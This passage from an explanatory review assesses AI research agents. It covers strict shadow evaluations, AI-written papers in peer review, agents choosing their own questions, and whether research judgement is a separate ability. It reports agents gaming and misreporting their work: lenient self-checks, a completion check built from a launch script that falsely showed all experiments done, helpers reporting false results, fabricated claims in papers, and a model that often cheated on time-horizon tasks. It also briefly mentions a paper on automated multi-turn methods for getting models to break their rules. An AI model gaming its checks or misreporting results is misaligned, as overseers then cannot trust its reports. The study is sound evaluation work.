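The zero pass rate makes the agents look worse than they are. A paper failed if it missed a single condition, and 128 of the 135 lacked adequate files or records, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. The more worrying failures are the 104 papers with inadequate analysis or explanation and the 83 that missed the scientific targets. There were no human submissions for comparison, so we don't know how many scientists would pass such a strict test. GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the highest-scoring agent.

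All 15 papers by Opus 4.8 failed Lee and colleagues' honesty checks, although Kirgis and colleagues found no significant misrepresentation by the same model. The two studies used different standards. Lee and colleagues counted any mismatch between a paper and its code, which can result from carelessness. Kirgis and colleagues had also told the main agent to double-check its helpers, and it caught all five false results that the helpers reported.

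The two studies agree more closely on how agents go wrong. Lee and colleagues read the logs of 64 runs and found that agents had checked their own work too leniently in 58 of them. In 34, an agent noticed that it had missed a requirement but wrote up the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. Claude Fable 5, for instance, wrote a check that its experiments were finished, but based it on its launch script rather than its original plan. The script left out four planned experiments, so the check reported that all 41 were complete.

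### AI-written papers in peer review

Some AI-written papers have done better with ordinary reviewers. Sakana AI's system AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers that went through blind review at an ICLR 2025 workshop. One scored above the acceptance threshold, and the developers withdrew it, as they had agreed beforehand. The system had come up with the idea, run the experiments and written the text, but people chose which papers to submit. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) quotes the developers as saying they "selected the most promising complete output".

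Zochi, a system from the company Intology, had a paper accepted into the main proceedings of ACL 2025, a leading conference on language technology. The main proceedings have a higher standard than workshops. The paper describes an automated way to get language models to break their own rules over a series of messages. According to Kirgis and colleagues, people helped to prepare the manuscript, review it internally and reply to the conference's reviewers. Replying to reviewers can require the sort of judgement that the agents in the shadow evaluations lacked.

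*Nature* published a fuller account of the AI Scientist in 2026. Fujimura notes that the account reports better papers from newer models and more computing time, but the system's own automated reviewer judged their quality. Another venue, Agents4Science, has accepted papers with AI systems as first authors.

A paper's acceptance is weak evidence of research ability, partly because peer review is inconsistent. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers independently. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed about roughly a quarter of the papers, and a second round of reviewing would have rejected about half of those accepted.

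These two figures imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If each accepts a share *a* of the papers and rejects half of those the other accepts, they disagree on a/2 + a/2 = *a* of all papers, so *a* is about 25%. Two committees that picked a quarter of the papers at random would disagree on 37.5% (2 × 0.25 × 0.75). The reviewers did clearly better than chance, but an author whose paper got in could not count on another committee accepting it.

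Undisclosed rejections weaken the evidence further. Automatically generating papers costs little, and a developer who submits ten poor ones, each with a 10% chance of acceptance, has a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted. Sakana AI disclosed that it had submitted three papers, but it had picked them from a larger set.

Reviewers also rarely check whether the experiments took place as described. Salunkhe and colleagues cite MLReplicate, a study of 45 papers by six automated research systems. An automated reviewer accepted ten of the papers, but 59% of the human reviews of those ten identified fabricated or unsupported claims. In another study they cite, language models gave AI-written papers an average of 6.1 out of 10, while human reviewers gave the same papers 3.8.

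Peer review is still a fair test in some ways, since chance affects human authors' papers too, and blind reviewers can't mark a paper down because an AI wrote it. Acceptance shows that a system can produce work that independent reviewers find competent. A paper can be accepted and still get the harsh grades seen in the shadow evaluations, because someone who has spent months on a question will notice flaws that a busy reviewer misses.

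### Agents that choose their own questions

Fujimura let the agents choose their own questions, whereas people supplied them in the shadow evaluations and in *Into the Unknown*. The instructions named no field and only suggested societal problems that open data could help study. The agent, running GPT-6.1 Sol, followed a set procedure. It listed at least six recent technologies, worked out what each made newly possible, and looked for people outside computer science who could now make a decision they couldn't before. It then wrote at least 12 candidate questions and discarded those that failed certain checks, for example because the answer followed from the definitions. GPT-6 Astra criticized the best five.

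All five runs produced a finished paper without any research advice from people. The first was a pilot run, and Fujimura decided to count it only after seeing three of the later results. One paper is about whether yearly satellite data can reveal changes in tree cover. Another is about how to choose training examples so that a mapping program finds more small wetlands.

Two other models, Gemini 4 Argon and Muse Wonder, reviewed each paper twice. Their average ratings, out of 5, were:

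| | Gemini 4 Argon | Muse Wonder |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 4.4 | 3.8 |
| Novelty | 3.0 | 2.2 |
| Generality | 2.6 | 2.0 |

In 19 of the 20 reviews, the reviewer thought the study's main answer was partly predictable from its design. Nobody has compared these ratings with human ones, and language models are poor judges of novelty, so the low novelty scores are weak evidence on their own.

The agents' choice of topic is more revealing. Agents in one run could not see the other runs, yet those in all five considered the same collection of satellite data, and four of the five papers used it. The procedure partly explains this overlap, because few recent technologies have both public output and public data to check it against.

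The instructions also influenced the agent's questions more than their length suggests, so whoever writes them does part of the choosing. In an earlier test run, the instructions named computer science as the field, and 7 of the agent's 15 questions were about compression, storage or caching, topics that resemble the limits the instructions had placed on the agent's own computer. After Fujimura replaced the field with one sentence about societal problems, 14 of 15 questions were about those. Other instructions changed at the same time, so the sentence may not explain the whole shift.

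The errors in these papers were mostly in interpretation. In one run, the agent tested whether satellite data helped to match similar wetlands and planned a control with scrambled data. The scrambled data changed the results as much as the real data did, but the draft's summary still presented the improvement as a finding. Claude Opus 5.5, which reviewed the drafts with access to all the records, caught the error, and the agent withdrew the claim.

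A much larger project suggests the same. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote studies on topics set by people and reviewed each other's work. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) concludes that the agents checked work reliably when they ran the code but had few new ideas. Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory to take part, 20 openly corrected some of their own claims before publishing them.

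### Is judgement a separate ability?

All of these failures might come from the length of the projects. On this view, research judgement is ordinary engineering skill sustained for weeks, and agents will acquire it as they learn to handle longer tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents seemed to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills needed for single steps.

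METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of expert human work, at which the model succeeds half the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated about 11 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40 hours. The estimate is especially uncertain because the model often cheated, and it rises above 270 hours if cheating counts as success. If 11 hours is roughly right, it is unsurprising that the model failed at a project that took people months.

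Several failures in the shadow evaluations fit this explanation. Forgetting instructions and misjudging a deadline are problems of managing a long project. In pilot runs without extended reasoning, Opus 4.8 reviewed the literature less thoroughly and wrote much worse, so some shortcomings shrink as models think for longer. Experimental judgement has also improved quickly on TasteVal's short projects.

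Agents may lack the ability to work without a reliable signal of progress, whatever the length of the task. Many of their most damaging decisions came early. Both agents in the main shadow evaluations gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours, when they had plenty of time and money left. Agents can also complete very long engineering projects, such as rebuilding gotree, when they can constantly check their work against the original.

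Recent figures from OpenAI fit this explanation better than one based on length alone. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks without help. If only length mattered, a model with an 11-hour horizon should finish well over half of them. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI and METR chose different tasks and may estimate their length differently.

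The clearest evidence comes from *SnyderBench*, a test that used short proposals rather than a long project. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, Hall and Myers (2026) asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, giving them summaries of 22 papers by James Snyder, a leading political scientist, as examples of good work. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of one of Snyder's papers, without knowing which was which. They judged separately which design would answer its question more convincingly and which proposal would teach us more about something important.

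GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time. Designs from almost all the leading models released in 2026 have won more often than not, but these models' questions mostly still lose. The models may have had an advantage on design, because many of Snyder's papers are decades old and methods for this kind of study have improved since. Still, length doesn't explain why a model that can plan a convincing study in a short proposal picks a less valuable question.

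Hall and Myers offer another explanation for the gap. Their human graders did not consistently agree on which questions were better. If experts can't agree on what makes a question good, models have no clear target to learn from, and a low score may reflect the graders' taste as much as the models' ability. Designs are easier to compare because whether the reasoning from cause to effect is flawed doesn't depend on the grader's taste.

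Research judgement is probably not a single ability. Agents now design experiments well when the question is clear, and longer memory and better planning should fix some of what went wrong in the shadow evaluations. Choosing a worthwhile question and knowing when to abandon an approach seem to depend on other abilities. Researchers could test this by giving agents open-ended questions that a person could answer in an afternoon. If agents failed at those too, the length of the task could not explain the failure, provided the graders could agree on what a good answer was.
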